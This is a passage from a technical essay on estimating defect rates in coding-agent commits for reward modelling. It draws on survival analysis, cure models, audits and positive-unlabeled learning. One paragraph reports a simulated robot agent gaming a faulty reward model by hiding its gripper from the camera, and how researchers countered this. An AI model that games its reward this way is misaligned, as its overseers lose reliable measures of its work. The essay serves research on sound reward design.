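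Gurov's preprint is the work of one researcher, covers one programming language, and examines all code in the projects, not agent code in particular. Gurov also withdraws several results from an earlier analysis of the same data. The preprint's warnings about measurement are more likely to apply to agent commits than its exact figures are.

### An event that a reward could defend

The most defensible event is a confirmed repair, meaning a later change that removes a defect introduced by the agent's commit, whether through a revert or an edit in place. This definition is still a proposal. It would treat the possible endings as follows:

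| What happens to the commit | How to record it |
|---|---|
| Someone repairs a defect it introduced | Count the event on that date |
| The team reverts it for another reason | Censor it on that date |
| Someone edits or rewrites part of it for another reason | Keep following the code that remains |
| Someone deletes or replaces all of it | Censor it on that date |
| Someone moves or reformats it | Keep following it |

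Under this definition, agents A and B would get the same score, because people repaired their remaining code at the same rate. An agent's score also wouldn't fall when a customer extended its code or dropped a feature.

Confirming each repair takes the most work. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues used a language model for this, and a person who checked 60 pairs it had labelled as direct fixes agreed with 54. That makes large-scale labelling plausible, but the check did not cover repairs that the initial search missed, which would include any fix made in a different file or after 30 days.

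Deletion is the hardest case because the project's history often doesn't record the reason for it. A developer can repeat the comparison of agents A and B, counting every deletion as a defect. This would raise A's monthly rate from 2% to 12% and B's from 2% to 3%. With a difference that large, the developer would need to read a random sample of the deletions and find out why the team removed the code before using the comparison as a reward.

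## Defects that are never found

Good records of repairs and deletions don't help with the commits that nobody touches again. Most are correct, but a few have defects that nobody will ever find. For example, a company may retire the billing function before the next leap year, when its bug would have appeared.

*A support vector machine-based cure rate model for interval censored data* points out that ordinary survival methods assume every subject will eventually have the event. In the running example, a constant hazard fitted to the first 30 days predicts that the team will revert 30% of commits by day 180 and 76% within two years, although only 20% are defective. The Kaplan–Meier curve avoids this error only because it does not extend beyond the data.

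### Mixture cure models

Medical statisticians have the same problem with cured cancer patients. Silva-Resende, Alvares and colleagues (2026), in *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time*, trace the standard solution, the mixture cure model, to Boag in 1949 and Berkson and Gage in 1952. The model divides the population into a susceptible group, whose members would all have the event given long enough follow-up, and a non-susceptible group, whose members never will. *A Bayesian Mixture Cure Rate Model for Estimating Short-Term and Long-Term Recidivism* applies the same division to former prisoners, some of whom never return to prison.

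If S_u(t) is the survival function of the susceptible group, the survival function of the whole population is

S(t) = non-susceptible share + susceptible share × S_u(t)

If the susceptible commits are exactly the defective ones, this is the formula for standing commits again, (1 − π) + π(1 − F(t)).

But some defective commits are not susceptible. Let s now be the share of defective commits whose defects somebody will eventually find and record, whatever the reason the others are missed. The susceptible share of all commits is then πs. The non-susceptible group contains the correct commits and the defective ones whose defects are never recorded. Fitting the model to revert dates can at best give πs, so a developer who assumes the remaining commits are all correct will overestimate how much of the code is correct.

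### Chapelle's delayed-feedback model

Advertisers want to know how likely a click on an advertisement is to lead to a conversion, such as a purchase. The conversion can come up to a month later, so a recent click without one may still lead to one. *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (Chapelle, 2014) handled this with what amounts to a mixture cure model. *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (Ktena, Myana and colleagues, 2019) describes that model as a logistic regression that predicts whether the person will ever convert, combined with an exponential distribution for the delay among those who do.

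| Symbol | In advertising | For a commit |
|---|---|---|
| x | Features of the person and the advertisement | The task, the edits and the project |
| p(x) | Chance that the click will ever lead to a conversion | Chance that the commit has a defect that someone will ever find |
| λ(x) | Daily conversion rate among future buyers who have not yet bought | Daily discovery rate among such defects while they are hidden |
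| d | Days from click to conversion | Days from merge to revert |
| e | Days since the click, with no conversion yet | Days since the merge, with no revert yet |

Each commit contributes one of two terms to the likelihood:

- A commit reverted after d days contributes p(x)λ(x)exp(−λ(x)d). It had a defect that someone could find, and the discovery came at d.
- A commit still standing after e days contributes 1 − p(x) + p(x)exp(−λ(x)e). Either there was nothing to find, or there was and nobody has found it yet.

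The second term is the censored likelihood from the survival models, so recent standing commits again have little influence on p. But Chapelle estimates λ from the data instead of taking the discovery curve as given.

Statisticians often fit cure models with an algorithm called expectation–maximization, which alternates between guessing the hidden group memberships and updating the parameters. Here is the calculation for the 1,000 commits on day 90, when 126 are reverted and 874 are standing, with the same p and λ for every commit:

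1. Start with a rough guess, such as p = 50% and a mean discovery time of 30 days.
2. Calculate the chance that each standing commit has a defect still to be found. Under this guess it is 4.7%, so the 874 standing commits count as about 41 hidden defects between them.
3. Update p by adding the reverts to the hidden defects and dividing by all commits. That gives (126 + 41)/1,000, or about 17%.
4. Update the mean discovery time by dividing the defects' total time in the code by the number of reverts. The reverted commits waited 4,756 days in total and the 41 hidden defects have waited 90 days each, so the new mean is about 67 days.
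5. Go back to step 2 with the new values, and stop when they no longer change.

The second round moves the estimates only slightly, to 17.0% and 69 days. Reaching the true values of 20% and 90 days takes dozens of rounds because many combinations of p and λ fit the data almost equally well.

When commits have features, step 3 becomes training a classifier and step 4 becomes fitting a delay model. *A multiple imputation approach to distinguish curative from life-prolonging effects* (2024) explains that the two can be fitted separately within each round because the likelihood splits into one factor for who is susceptible and another for when the event happens, once the hidden group memberships are filled in. Chapelle trains both parts jointly. According to Ktena and colleagues, only the model of p(x) is kept after training. A developer could likewise keep p(x) as a reward model, since it gives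 a prediction on the day of the merge.

For advertisers p(x) is the quantity of interest, but for commits it leaves out every defect that nobody will find. A missed defect is still a defect, whereas a sale after an advertising dataset's deadline doesn't count as a conversion. *Follow the Prophet* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2021) uses a public dataset from the advertising company Criteo in which about 60% of the conversions came within a day of the click and 95% within three weeks. A click with no conversion after 30 days counts as having none, so anyone can wait a month and check the model against complete labels. Commits have no deadline after which their labels are complete.

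### The same reverts from different defect shares

Three projects with 1,000 commits each can have the same number of reverts on day 30 even if they differ in how many commits are defective and how those defects are discovered. In the first, 20% of commits are defective and discovery takes 90 days on average. In the second, 10% are defective and discovery takes about 36 days on average. In the third, 20% are defective, but only half of those defects can ever be found, and finding them also takes about 36 days on average.

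| | 20% defective, found slowly | 10% defective, found quickly | 20% defective, half never found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverted by day 30 | 57 (5.7%) | 57 (5.7%) | 57 (5.7%) |
| Reverted by day 90 | 126 (12.6%) | 92 (9.2%) | 92 (9.2%) |
| Reverted by day 180 | 173 (17.3%) | 99 (9.9%) | 99 (9.9%) |
| Standing but defective on day 30 | 143 | 43 | 143 |
| Standing but defective on day 180 | 27 | 1 | 101 |
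| Defective share among standing commits on day 180 | 3.3% | 0.1% | 11.2% |

With longer follow-up, the developer can distinguish the project with slow discovery from the other two. Suppose the developer fits Chapelle's model, which has exactly the right form, to the slow project, and every commit has the same follow-up. The standard error of the estimated defect share is about 23 percentage points on day 30, which is too large for the estimate to be useful. It falls to 4 points by day 90 and 1.7 by day 180.

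The problem is even worse in small samples. For the five commits used to illustrate Kaplan–Meier, the likelihood of a 60% defect share with a mean discovery time of 50 days differs by less than 0.1% from that of a 100% share with a mean of 100 days.

*A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (2026) distinguishes two meanings of identifiability that explain this result. In theory, choosing a standard distribution for the susceptible group's event times, such as a Weibull or log-normal, is enough to determine the parameters. In practice, the data must also cover a long enough period to distinguish late events from events that will never happen.

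Neither condition distinguishes the last two columns of the table. Their revert curves are identical, so even with a million commits and ten years of follow-up, the developer could not tell from the reverts whether the unreverted commits are nearly all correct or more than a tenth defective.

### Sufficient follow-up

Maller and Zhou originally defined follow-up as sufficient if the longest possible observation is at least as long as the longest possible time to the event. That is too strict for most studies, since some cancers can return after 20 years. *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction* (Yuen and Musta, 2024) therefore calls follow-up "practically" sufficient if the chance that a susceptible person has the event after the study ends is below a small threshold, such as 1%.

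If the mean discovery time is 90 days, 99% of the discoverable defects are found by day 415; if the mean is 36 days, they are found by day 166. A study that ended on day 180 would therefore be long enough for the second and third projects in the table but much too short for the first.

Analysts often look for a plateau, a long flat stretch at the end of the Kaplan–Meier curve. Yuen and Musta warn that judging the plateau by eye can lead analysts to overestimate the cured share. A curve can look flat because few subjects remain under observation or because the remaining events take a very long time to occur. In software, it can also flatten because the remaining defects are in code that nobody runs. In the project where half the defects never surface, the curve has a real plateau with 90% of commits still standing, but only 80% of all commits are correct.

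An early test for sufficient follow-up used the gap between the last event and the longest follow-up. In simulations, *Testing for sufficient follow-up in censored survival data by using extremes* (2023) found that a test from this line of work had error rates well above their intended level, especially with longer follow-up. Yuen and Musta instead look at how often events are still occurring when the study ends. They recommend assuming that follow-up is insufficient unless there is strong evidence otherwise, because wrongly trusting a plateau does more harm than waiting unnecessarily.

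Their test requires the analyst to name a time after which the event is almost impossible. In the project with quick discovery, reverts are arriving about 53 days apart by day 180. If the developer thinks defects could surface up to two years after the merge, the test requires reverts to be more than about 550 days apart, before allowing for sampling error. The developer would have to keep waiting, although the team has already found more than 99% of the defects. A shorter limit would end the wait sooner, but the developer can't tell from the revert dates which limit is right.

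Silva-Resende and colleagues compare the last point of the Kaplan–Meier curve with the plateau that a fitted cure model predicts. On day 90 of the running example, 87.4% of commits are standing and the correct model predicts a plateau of 80%, a gap of 7.4 percentage points. The fitted curve also shows how much longer to wait. It comes within one percentage point of the plateau on day 270, when 5% of the defects are still hidden. This estimate is useful for planning, but it depends on the curve keeping its assumed shape after the last day of data.

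A busy web server and a yearly billing job may need different waiting times. Yuen, Musta and Van Keilegom (2025), in *Testing for sufficient follow-up in cure models with categorical covariates*, extend the test to groups with different cure rates and event times. They found that requiring every group to pass its own test is too conservative.

### How late real defects surface

Defects can go undiscovered until long after the code's release. In *An Empirical Study of Dormant Bugs*, Chen, Nagappan and colleagues (2014) examined 20 open-source systems from the Apache Software Foundation. They called a bug dormant if nobody reported it until after the next version came out. In the median version, 33% of the bugs introduced were dormant, and 18.9% of the bugs reported against a version came from an earlier one.

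Defects found late also tend to have different causes. Chen and colleagues read 714 bug reports, half of them about dormant bugs. The dormant bugs came mostly from corner cases and wrong control flow, where the program took the wrong path through its code, while the others came mostly from functions whose main behavior was wrong. The leap-year defect is a typical corner case. A single exponential curve fitted to the early discoveries would therefore probably underestimate how long the rest take to find.

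Ahluwalia, Di Penta and Falessi (2020), in *On the Need of Removing Last Releases of Data*, cite their earlier finding that, on average, most defects in a project stayed dormant, or undiscovered, for more than 20% of its releases. They call the resulting errors in defect datasets "snoring". A class, which is a unit of code, snores if it has defects but all of them are still dormant when it is labeled, so it is wrongly labeled defect-free.

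In *The Impact of Dormant Defects on Defect Prediction*, Falessi, Ahluwalia and Di Penta (2021) labelled the same code from 19 Apache projects twice. The early labels used only the defects known when the training period ended, and the late labels used all defects known by the end of the project's data. In the Bookkeeper project, the early labels marked 167 classes as defective and the late labels marked 836, counting each class once per release. The published counts imply that the early labels missed 46% of the defective classes in the median project, and between 2% and 82% across all projects.

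Falessi and colleagues then trained 15 kinds of classifier on each set of labels. Training on the early labels reduced recall, the share of defective classes that a classifier catches, by about 90% in the median case. Precision, the share of its warnings that are correct, did not change significantly for most classifiers. Because so many defective classes were labeled as sound, the classifiers learned to raise too few warnings. A reward model trained to treat every unreverted commit as correct could fail similarly by giving high scores to commits that resemble those with hidden defects.

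The researchers also tried removing recent classes marked as non-defective while keeping those already known to be defective. Removing them from the last release raised recall by 41% and precision by 17%, on average. Removing them from the last two releases raised recall by 67% and left precision almost unchanged. Removing them from the last four lowered precision by 39%, because the classifiers had less data and the data were older. The best cutoff for agent commits would depend on how quickly people find defects in those commits, so the two-release cutoff doesn't transfer directly.

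Incomplete labels can also mislead a developer who is choosing between models. Ahluwalia and colleagues found that testing classifiers on snoring data, where some defects have not yet been discovered, produced a ranking only slightly correlated with the true one and rarely identified the best classifier.

Even the late labels may be incomplete. Falessi and colleagues dropped the last half of each project's releases to keep the remaining error at about 1%, but they also cite their earlier finding that more than 25% of defective classes were still missing after such a cut. The two figures are hard to reconcile. None of these studies can count defects that nobody has reported, so their figures measure only late discovery, and the share of defects that are never found is unknown.

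### Audits, second inspections and planted defects

The most direct way for a developer to learn about hidden defects is to have skilled people examine a random sample of unreverted commits, each much more thoroughly than in a normal review.

Suppose the developer audits 100 of the 943 standing commits on day 30 and finds 15 defective. That implies about 141 defective commits among all 943. Adding the 57 reverts gives an estimated defect share of 20%, with a 95% interval of roughly 13% to 26%. The estimated discovery probability is 29%, since 57 of about 198 defects have been found. In the project with a defect share of 10%, the same audit would find about five defective commits.

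An audit can also distinguish the two projects with identical revert curves. If auditors examined 100 standing commits on day 180, they would expect to find about 11 defects in the project where half of all defects never surface, and probably none in the other. The sample must be random, or random within groups such as busy and quiet code. Auditors who choose suspicious-looking commits will find more defects per commit but won't learn what share of all commits is defective.

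Auditors also miss defects. If they catch only 70% of them, they find about 11 instead of 15 in the day-30 audit, and the estimated defect share falls to about 16%. The developer must know what share the auditors miss to correct for this.

Capture–recapture is one way to find out. Biologists use it to count fish by catching some, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. For defects, the marks are the reverts. The developer gives the auditors a random sample of all merged commits, including the reverted ones, without revealing which are which. If reverts and audits find defects independently, then

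total defects ≈ defects found by reverts × defects found by auditors / defects found by both

Suppose a sample of 200 commits contains 40 defective ones, 25 of which have been reverted by day 90. Auditors find 24 defects, including 15 of the 25 that were reverted. The estimated total is 25 × 24 / 15, or 40, which is correct here because the auditors caught 60% of both the reverted defects and the hidden ones.

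That last condition may fail, because the defects that users miss may also be hard for auditors to see. The root causes in Chen and colleagues' study suggest this. If the auditors find 15 of the 25 reverted defects but only 6 of the 15 hidden ones, the estimate falls to 25 × 21 / 15, or 35. The calculation also leaves out any defect that neither users nor auditors could notice. Capture–recapture is therefore more likely to underestimate the defect share than to overestimate it.

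Developers can plant known defects to estimate the probability that a defect is discovered. If they insert 50 and the usual process finds 14 within 30 days, the probability of discovery by day 30 is about 28%. Dividing the revert rate of 5.7% by 28% gives a defect share of 20%, although with only 50 planted defects the 95% interval runs from about 14% to 37%.

The planted defects must be as hard to find as the agent's own. If they are twice as easy to find, the process finds 28 of them and the estimated defect share drops to 10%. Planting defects in software that customers rely on would also be reckless. A team can instead plant them in a test copy, or in changes awaiting review if it removes them before release. But then it measures what testers and reviewers find, which may differ from what users would find. Planted defects are better suited to checking the auditors, because auditors can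 work on a copy that nobody else uses.

Some methods of learning from unlabelled commits need π as an input, and an audit can estimate it, with a margin of error. Auditors have to repeat the audit when a new checkpoint may make different kinds of mistakes, which is a lot of work if checkpoints change every few hours. Comparing similar checkpoints this way is also slow, because auditors would have to examine hundreds of commits from each.

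## Learning from defective and unlabelled commits

An audit estimates the share of defective commits in a group, but a reward model must score each commit. Suppose a team's reverted commits often contain date calculations. An unreverted commit that also calculates dates is then more likely to be defective than one that corrects a spelling mistake, even if the team merged both on the same day. Positive-unlabeled learning uses such similarities to reverted commits, and it doesn't require any commits that have been confirmed as correct.

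### From the chance of a label to the chance of a defect

A commit is labelled if someone has recorded a defect against it. An ordinary classifier trained to tell labelled commits from unlabelled ones estimates g(x), the probability that a commit with features x, such as the task, the edits and the project, is labelled. *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Elkan and Noto, 2008) showed how to convert g(x) into the probability that the commit is defective.

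If nobody reverts a correct commit, a labelled commit must be defective and someone must have discovered the defect:

P(labelled | x) = P(defective | x) × P(labelled | defective, x)

Elkan and Noto then assume that the last factor has the same value, c, for every defective commit, whatever its features. That gives

P(labelled | x) = c × P(defective | x)

so dividing g(x) by c gives the probability of a defect. For a commit without a label, the probability is lower, because a defect might already have come to light. A share (1 − c)g(x)/c of commits with features x are defective and unlabelled, and a share 1 − g(x) are unlabelled. Dividing the first by the second gives

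w(x) = P(defective | x, unlabelled) = (1 − c)/c × g(x)/(1 − g(x))

On day 30 of the running example, c is F(30), or 28.3%, and 5.7% of commits have a label. The formula gives 2.53 × 0.060 = 0.152, which matches the 15.2% defective share we found earlier among standing commits.

Features make the result more specific. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 commits contain date calculations, and half of those are defective.

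| | Date calculations | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Merged commits | 200 | 800 |
| Defective | 100 | 100 |
| Reverted by day 30 | 28 | 28 |
| Chance of a label, g(x) | 14.2% | 3.5% |
| Chance of a defect at merge, g(x)/c | 50% | 12.5% |
| Chance of a defect if still standing, w(x) | 41.7% | 9.3% |

Elkan and Noto train the final classifier on two copies of each unlabelled example. A standing commit with date calculations would appear once as defective, with a weight of 0.417, and once as correct, with a weight of 0.583. Each reverted commit appears only once, as defective, with a weight of 1.

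The method needs a value for c, which Elkan and Noto estimate by averaging g(x) over labelled examples held back from training. In a simulation where c was 0.2, they got 0.193. But the estimate is right only if every example that looks like a labelled one belongs to the known class. Commits rarely meet this condition, since the same kind of edit can be right in one place and wrong in another. In the table, averaging g(x) over the reverted commits gives 8.9%, while the true c is 28.3%. The lower figure would imply that 64% of all commits are defective. A developer should therefore get c or π from outside the classifier, for example from an audit.

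### A loss without any correct commits

Another approach changes the loss instead of the examples. Let ℓ(x, correct) be the classifier's loss on a commit if the right answer is "correct", and ℓ(x, defective) its loss if the right answer is "defective". Write E_def, E_cor and E_all for averages over the defective commits, the correct commits and all merged commits. The developer would like to minimise

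R = π E_def[ℓ(x, defective)] + (1 − π) E_cor[ℓ(x, correct)]

The second term is a problem because the developer has no confirmed correct commits. But the merged commits as a whole are a mixture of the two classes, so

E_all[ℓ(x, correct)] = π E_def[ℓ(x, correct)] + (1 − π) E_cor[ℓ(x, correct)]

Solving this for the missing term and substituting it gives

R = π E_def[ℓ(x, defective)] + E_all[ℓ(x, correct)] − π E_def[ℓ(x, correct)]

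The middle term treats every merged commit as correct. The last term uses the known defects to subtract the resulting error. This gives an unbiased estimate of R, one that averages out to the true value over many samples.

The first version of this idea, which du Plessis, Niu and Sugiyama published in *Analysis of Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2014), counts classification errors:

error rate = 2π × share of defective commits missed + share of all commits flagged − π

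Suppose a classifier flags every commit with date calculations. It misses half the defective commits and flags 20% of all commits, so the formula gives an error rate of 2 × 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.2. Counting directly gives the same answer, since out of 1,000 commits the classifier misses 100 defective ones and wrongly flags 100 correct ones.

Du Plessis and colleagues also worked out what happens if the developer uses a wrong defect share, π̂, instead of the true share, π. Training should weight missed defects in proportion to π, but it weights them in proportion to 2π̂ − π. If π̂ is less than half of π, this weight is negative, and training favours a classifier that misses defects. This would happen in the running example if the developer used the day-30 revert rate of 5.7% as the defect share. With the day-90 rate of 12.6%, missed defects would count about a quarter as much as they should.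 Du Plessis and colleagues conclude that an accurate estimate matters most when the known class is a small part of the total, as defective commits usually are.

### When the estimated loss falls below zero

The subtraction causes trouble with flexible models such as neural networks, which can memorise the known defects. Suppose that on day 30 a model gives each of the 57 reverted commits a 99.9% chance of being defective and each of the 943 standing commits a 5% chance. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability, the first term of R is almost zero, the second is 0.44 and the third is 1.38. The total is −0.94, although the loss computed from the true labels can't be negative. If the probability for the reverted commits rises to 99.99%, the total falls to −1.27. The model can therefore keep lowering the loss during training without learning anything about the 143 hidden defects.

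Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, fixed this by putting a floor under the part that should equal the loss on correct commits:

R = π E_def[ℓ(x, defective)] + max{0, E_all[ℓ(x, correct)] − π E_def[ℓ(x, correct)]}

With the floor, the model gains almost nothing by becoming more confident about commits it has memorised. During training, the algorithm calculates the difference on small batches of examples and, if the difference falls too far below zero, takes a step to raise it.

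Kiryo and colleagues tested the floor by training a network to tell even from odd handwritten digits, with 100 labelled images and 59,900 unlabelled ones. Without the floor, the network's error on new images soon fell but then rose. With it, the network ended up more accurate than one trained on 100 labelled images of one class and 50 of the other. The floor makes the estimate slightly too high on average, but this bias shrinks exponentially as the data grows.

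A reward model built on a large language model would be far more flexible than that network and might have only a few dozen reverts to learn from, so a developer would probably need the correction. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) develops another non-negative loss for cases where one class is much rarer than the other and its unlabelled members are hard to separate from the rest. Defective commits fit that description fairly well.

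### Which commits belong in the unlabelled sample

E_all is an average over all merged commits, including those the team has reverted. Kiryo and colleagues assume two separate samples, one from the known class and one from the whole population, but a project's history is a single set of commits in which only the reverted ones are labelled. Elkan and Noto's weights are designed for this single-sample case.

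It is easy to mix up the two and use only the standing commits as the unlabelled sample in the unbiased loss. On day 30, 15.2% of those commits are defective, but the formula still subtracts 20%, so defective commits have a weight of −4.8% in the part of the loss that treats commits as correct. With a negative weight, the estimated loss can fall without limit even with infinite data, which makes this error different from memorisation. The error grows over time. By day 180, only 3.3% of the standing commits are defective, and the weight is −16.7%.

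To avoid this, the developer can put the reverted commits back into the unlabelled sample, so that each appears once as a known defect and once as an unlabelled member of the population. Alternatively, the developer can keep only the standing commits in that sample and correct the coefficients. On day 30, the developer would multiply the standing commits' average loss by 0.943 instead of 1, and subtract 0.143 instead of 0.2 times the average over known defects.

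### Known defects are not a random draw

Both methods treat the reverted commits as representative of all defective commits. This relies on an assumption Elkan and Noto call "selected completely at random", which means that every member of the known class has the same chance of being labelled. For commits, that chance is the discovery probability F(t), so the assumption holds only if every commit has had the same follow-up and use, and every defect is equally easy to notice.

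Unequal follow-up alone can badly distort the result. Suppose half the commits are 14 days old and half are 180 days old, and 20% of each group are defective. The average discovery probability is 50.4%. If the features reveal a commit's age, dividing each group's rate of discovered defects by that average gives an estimated defect share of 5.7% for the new commits and 34.3% for the old ones. The name of the checkpoint that wrote the code would reveal the age, so the latest checkpoint would again look best.

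Differences in the kind of defect have a similar effect, even when all commits are the same age. Suppose half the commits are in code that crashes the program when it fails, and the other half are in code that fails by producing a wrong result that few people check.

| On day 90 | Failures crash the program | Failures give a wrong result |
|---|---|---|
| Merged commits | 500 | 500 |
| Defective | 100 | 100 |
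| Discovered | 70 | 10 |
| Estimated defect share, using one c of 40% | 35% | 5% |
| Estimated chance that a standing commit is defective | 24.4% | 3.1% |
| True chance that a standing commit is defective | 7.0% | 18.4% |

Unreverted commits are more likely to be defective if their failures are quiet. The classifier rates these commits as less likely to be defective, because it was trained on few labelled examples of quiet failures.

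### Letting the discovery probability vary

The first of Elkan and Noto's equations doesn't require a constant c. The developer can stop there and let the last factor depend on the commit's features and its follow-up. If p(x) is the probability that a commit with features x is defective, then

P(labelled by t | x) = p(x) × c(x, t)

where c(x, t) is the discovery probability for defective commits with those features. The probability that such a commit is still standing is 1 − p(x)c(x, t), which is the survival function again. Its negative logarithm is the censored loss from the section on hazard models. The weight for a standing commit becomes

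w(x, t) = p(x)(1 − c(x, t)) / (1 − p(x)c(x, t))

This is the formula for the defective share among standing commits, applied separately to each kind of commit. With discovery probabilities of 70% and 10%, it gives the correct values in the table, 7.0% and 18.4%.

Positive-unlabeled learning and survival analysis therefore use the same equation, but ordinary positive-unlabeled learning discards the dates of merges and reverts, which a hazard model keeps. A hazard model fitted to reverts can't distinguish code with few defects from code whose defects are hard to find, whereas positive-unlabeled learning separates the true state of a commit from its label. Chapelle's model of delayed purchases uses the dates and also keeps this separation, with c(x, t) = 1 − exp(−λ(x)t), although its p(x) covers only the defects that someone will eventually find.

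The unbiased loss can also use a varying c. If a defect had a 28.3% chance of being discovered, each revert represents 1/0.283, or about 3.53, defective commits, made up of the reverted commit and 2.53 others among the standing commits. The developer can therefore count each revert as 3.53 defective commits and subtract 2.53 from the number of standing commits counted as correct. On day 30, the 57 reverts then represent about 200 defective commits, and the 943 standing commits represent about 800 correct ones. This version needs no value for π, but it becomes unstable when c is small and has no reverts to count when c is zero. For the quiet failures in the table, each revert would count ten times, so a handful of reverts would determine most of the result.

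The probability c(x, t) is hard to estimate. *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* calls such case-specific labelling probabilities propensity scores, and observes that existing methods must either estimate them or make overly restrictive assumptions about how examples are labelled. The data show only the product p(x)c(x, t), so we can't separate p(x) from c(x, t) using revert counts alone, just as we can't separate π from F(t).

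Merge dates and usage records can help agent developers separate the probability that a commit was defective when merged from the probability that someone has discovered the defect. The discovery probability is zero at the merge and rises as people use the code, while the probability that the commit was defective when merged stays the same. As with cure models, developers can't use this information to identify defects that nobody will ever find.

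### Hidden vulnerabilities in Firefox

There is direct evidence that known defects can differ from hidden ones. Croft, Babar and Chen (2022), in *Noisy Label Learning for Security Defects*, studied security vulnerabilities in 22 releases of Firefox. For each release, they counted the vulnerabilities that Mozilla reported during development of the next release. They then checked whether the faulty lines behind vulnerabilities discovered later were already in earlier releases.

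They counted 443 reported vulnerabilities, 1,341 latent ones that were present in a release but not yet discovered, and 474 that Mozilla had fixed without announcing them as security problems. Treating every file without a reported vulnerability as safe would have mislabelled about four times as many vulnerabilities as were reported.

The time to discovery depended on the type of vulnerability. Buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory, stayed latent for 209 days on average, compared with 26 days for failures to check input properly. Latent and unannounced vulnerabilities were also more common in the folders for media and for communication between processes than reported ones were. Both findings contradict the random-labelling assumption. Vulnerabilities are a special kind of defect, and the code predates coding agents, so the exact differences may not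 apply to agent commits.

Croft and colleagues also tried several ways of learning from the incomplete labels. The table gives the AUC for predicting which files in a later release had vulnerabilities.

| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Treat every file without a report as safe | 0.704 |
| Elkan and Noto's correction | 0.733 |
| Find files least like the vulnerable ones, then use them to relabel the rest | 0.773 |
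| Train with the latent and unannounced vulnerabilities included | 0.886 |

The gain from Elkan and Noto's correction was not statistically significant. Dividing by c can't have caused it, because that leaves the order of the scores unchanged, and AUC depends only on the order. The data that the method holds back, or differences in tuning, are more likely explanations. The relabelling method produced a significant gain, but still fell far short of the result with the extra labels. When Croft and colleagues used it to find the hidden vulnerabilities, it caught 56% of those they knew about, but only 2.9% of the files it flagged had a known one. Some of the other flagged files may have had undiscovered vulnerabilities, but a reward that penalised every flagged file would probably still punish a lot of sound code.

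### Early uses in reward learning

Researchers first applied positive-unlabeled learning to reward models in robotics, where the known examples were successes. *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (Xu and Denil, 2019) used a simulated walking figure and a simulated robot arm that had to lift an object or stack two cubes. In one common method, a classifier learns to distinguish an expert's demonstrations from the agent's own attempts, and the agent earns a higher reward the more its behaviour looks like the expert's. But once the agent begins to succeed, its successes are still labelled as failures, so the classifier can separate the two sources only by irrelevant visual details.

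Xu and Denil instead treated the agent's attempts as an unlabelled mixture of success and failure. They used Kiryo and colleagues' loss, with the expert demonstrations as the known class. On the walking task, every method came close to the expert. On lifting, agents trained with this loss reached near-expert performance and learned faster than those trained with the ordinary method. On stacking, they did much better than with the ordinary method but did not match the expert.

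Xu and Denil used a fixed value for the share of successes among the agent's attempts, which corresponds to π. On the lifting task, the classifier labelled nearly everything a failure when this value was low and nearly everything a success when it was high. A value of 0.5 worked best. Xu and Denil acknowledge that a fixed value isn't strictly correct, since the share should rise as the agent improves. For a coding agent, π should also change, falling as the policy improves, so each new checkpoint would need a new estimate.

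Xu and Denil also used the method to stop an agent from exploiting a faulty reward model. On the lifting task, the agent had learned to move its gripper out of the camera's view, and the reward model kept giving a high reward even after the agent dropped the object. They trained a second classifier to recognise situations where the reward model was reliable, using the reward model's training data as the known class, and set the reward to zero everywhere else. The resulting agents lifted about as well as agents trained on the true reward.

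In *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*, Żołna, Novikov and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to stored data, without letting the agent practise. For each of four tasks with a simulated arm, they had 8,000 recorded episodes and used between 161 and 298 successful ones per task as demonstrations. They trained a reward model on the demonstrations and the unlabelled remainder, scored all the recordings with it, and trained the agent using those scores. They set the share of successes in the unbiased loss to 0.5, although only about a quarter of the episodes were successful.

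| Source of the reward | Sliding task | Stacking a banana |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for demonstrations, 0 for everything else | 58 | 208 |
| Reward model without the positive-unlabeled loss | 173 | 232 |
| Reward model with the positive-unlabeled loss | 214 | 257 |
| True reward | 312 | 300 |

The numbers are average returns, so higher is better. Giving a reward of zero to everything without a label was the worst choice on both tasks. On the sliding task, most of the improvement came from having any reward model, and the positive-unlabeled loss added a smaller amount. Żołna and colleagues found that performance dropped on three of the four tasks when they left out that loss and relied on general measures against overfitting.

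### ImplicitRM

The closest work to a reward model for commits concerns chatbots. Users rarely rate an answer, but they sometimes copy it, which suggests that they found it useful. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, propose a method called ImplicitRM for learning from such behaviour. They write the recorded feedback Y as a product:

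Y = Y* × T

Y* is 1 if the user is satisfied, and T is 1 if the user is someone who copies an answer when satisfied. A copy appears in the log only if both are 1. This gives four groups, three of which look the same in the log. The last column adds a proposed counterpart for commits.

| Satisfied? | Acts? | Log | Counterpart for a commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Copy | Defective and discovered |
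| Yes | No | No copy | Defective and still hidden |
| No | Yes | No copy | Correct, but a defect would have come to light by now |
| No | No | No copy | Correct, and a defect would still be hidden |

ImplicitRM trains one model for p(x), the chance that the user is satisfied, and another for c(x), the chance that the user acts. For an answer without a copy, it calculates the probability of each remaining group:

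- satisfied but did not act: p(1 − c)/(1 − pc)
- dissatisfied but would have acted: (1 − p)c/(1 − pc)
- dissatisfied and would not have acted: (1 − p)(1 − c)/(1 − pc)

If p is 50% and c is 20%, these are 44.4%, 11.1% and 44.4%. The first is the weight w with a varying c. The training objective for the satisfaction model is then an ordinary cross-entropy loss with a partial label:

loss = −q log p(x) − (1 − q) log(1 − p(x))

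where q is 1 for a copied answer and 44.4% for the uncopied one in the example. The model for c(x) has a similar loss, with the probability of acting as its label. Training alternates between recalculating the group probabilities and updating the two models, much like the calculation for hidden defects in the section on cure models.

Wang and colleagues compared the method with others on three datasets using R², the share of the variation in users' true preferences that a model's predictions explain.

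| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat every missing copy as dissatisfaction | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Unbiased loss | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Non-negative loss | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
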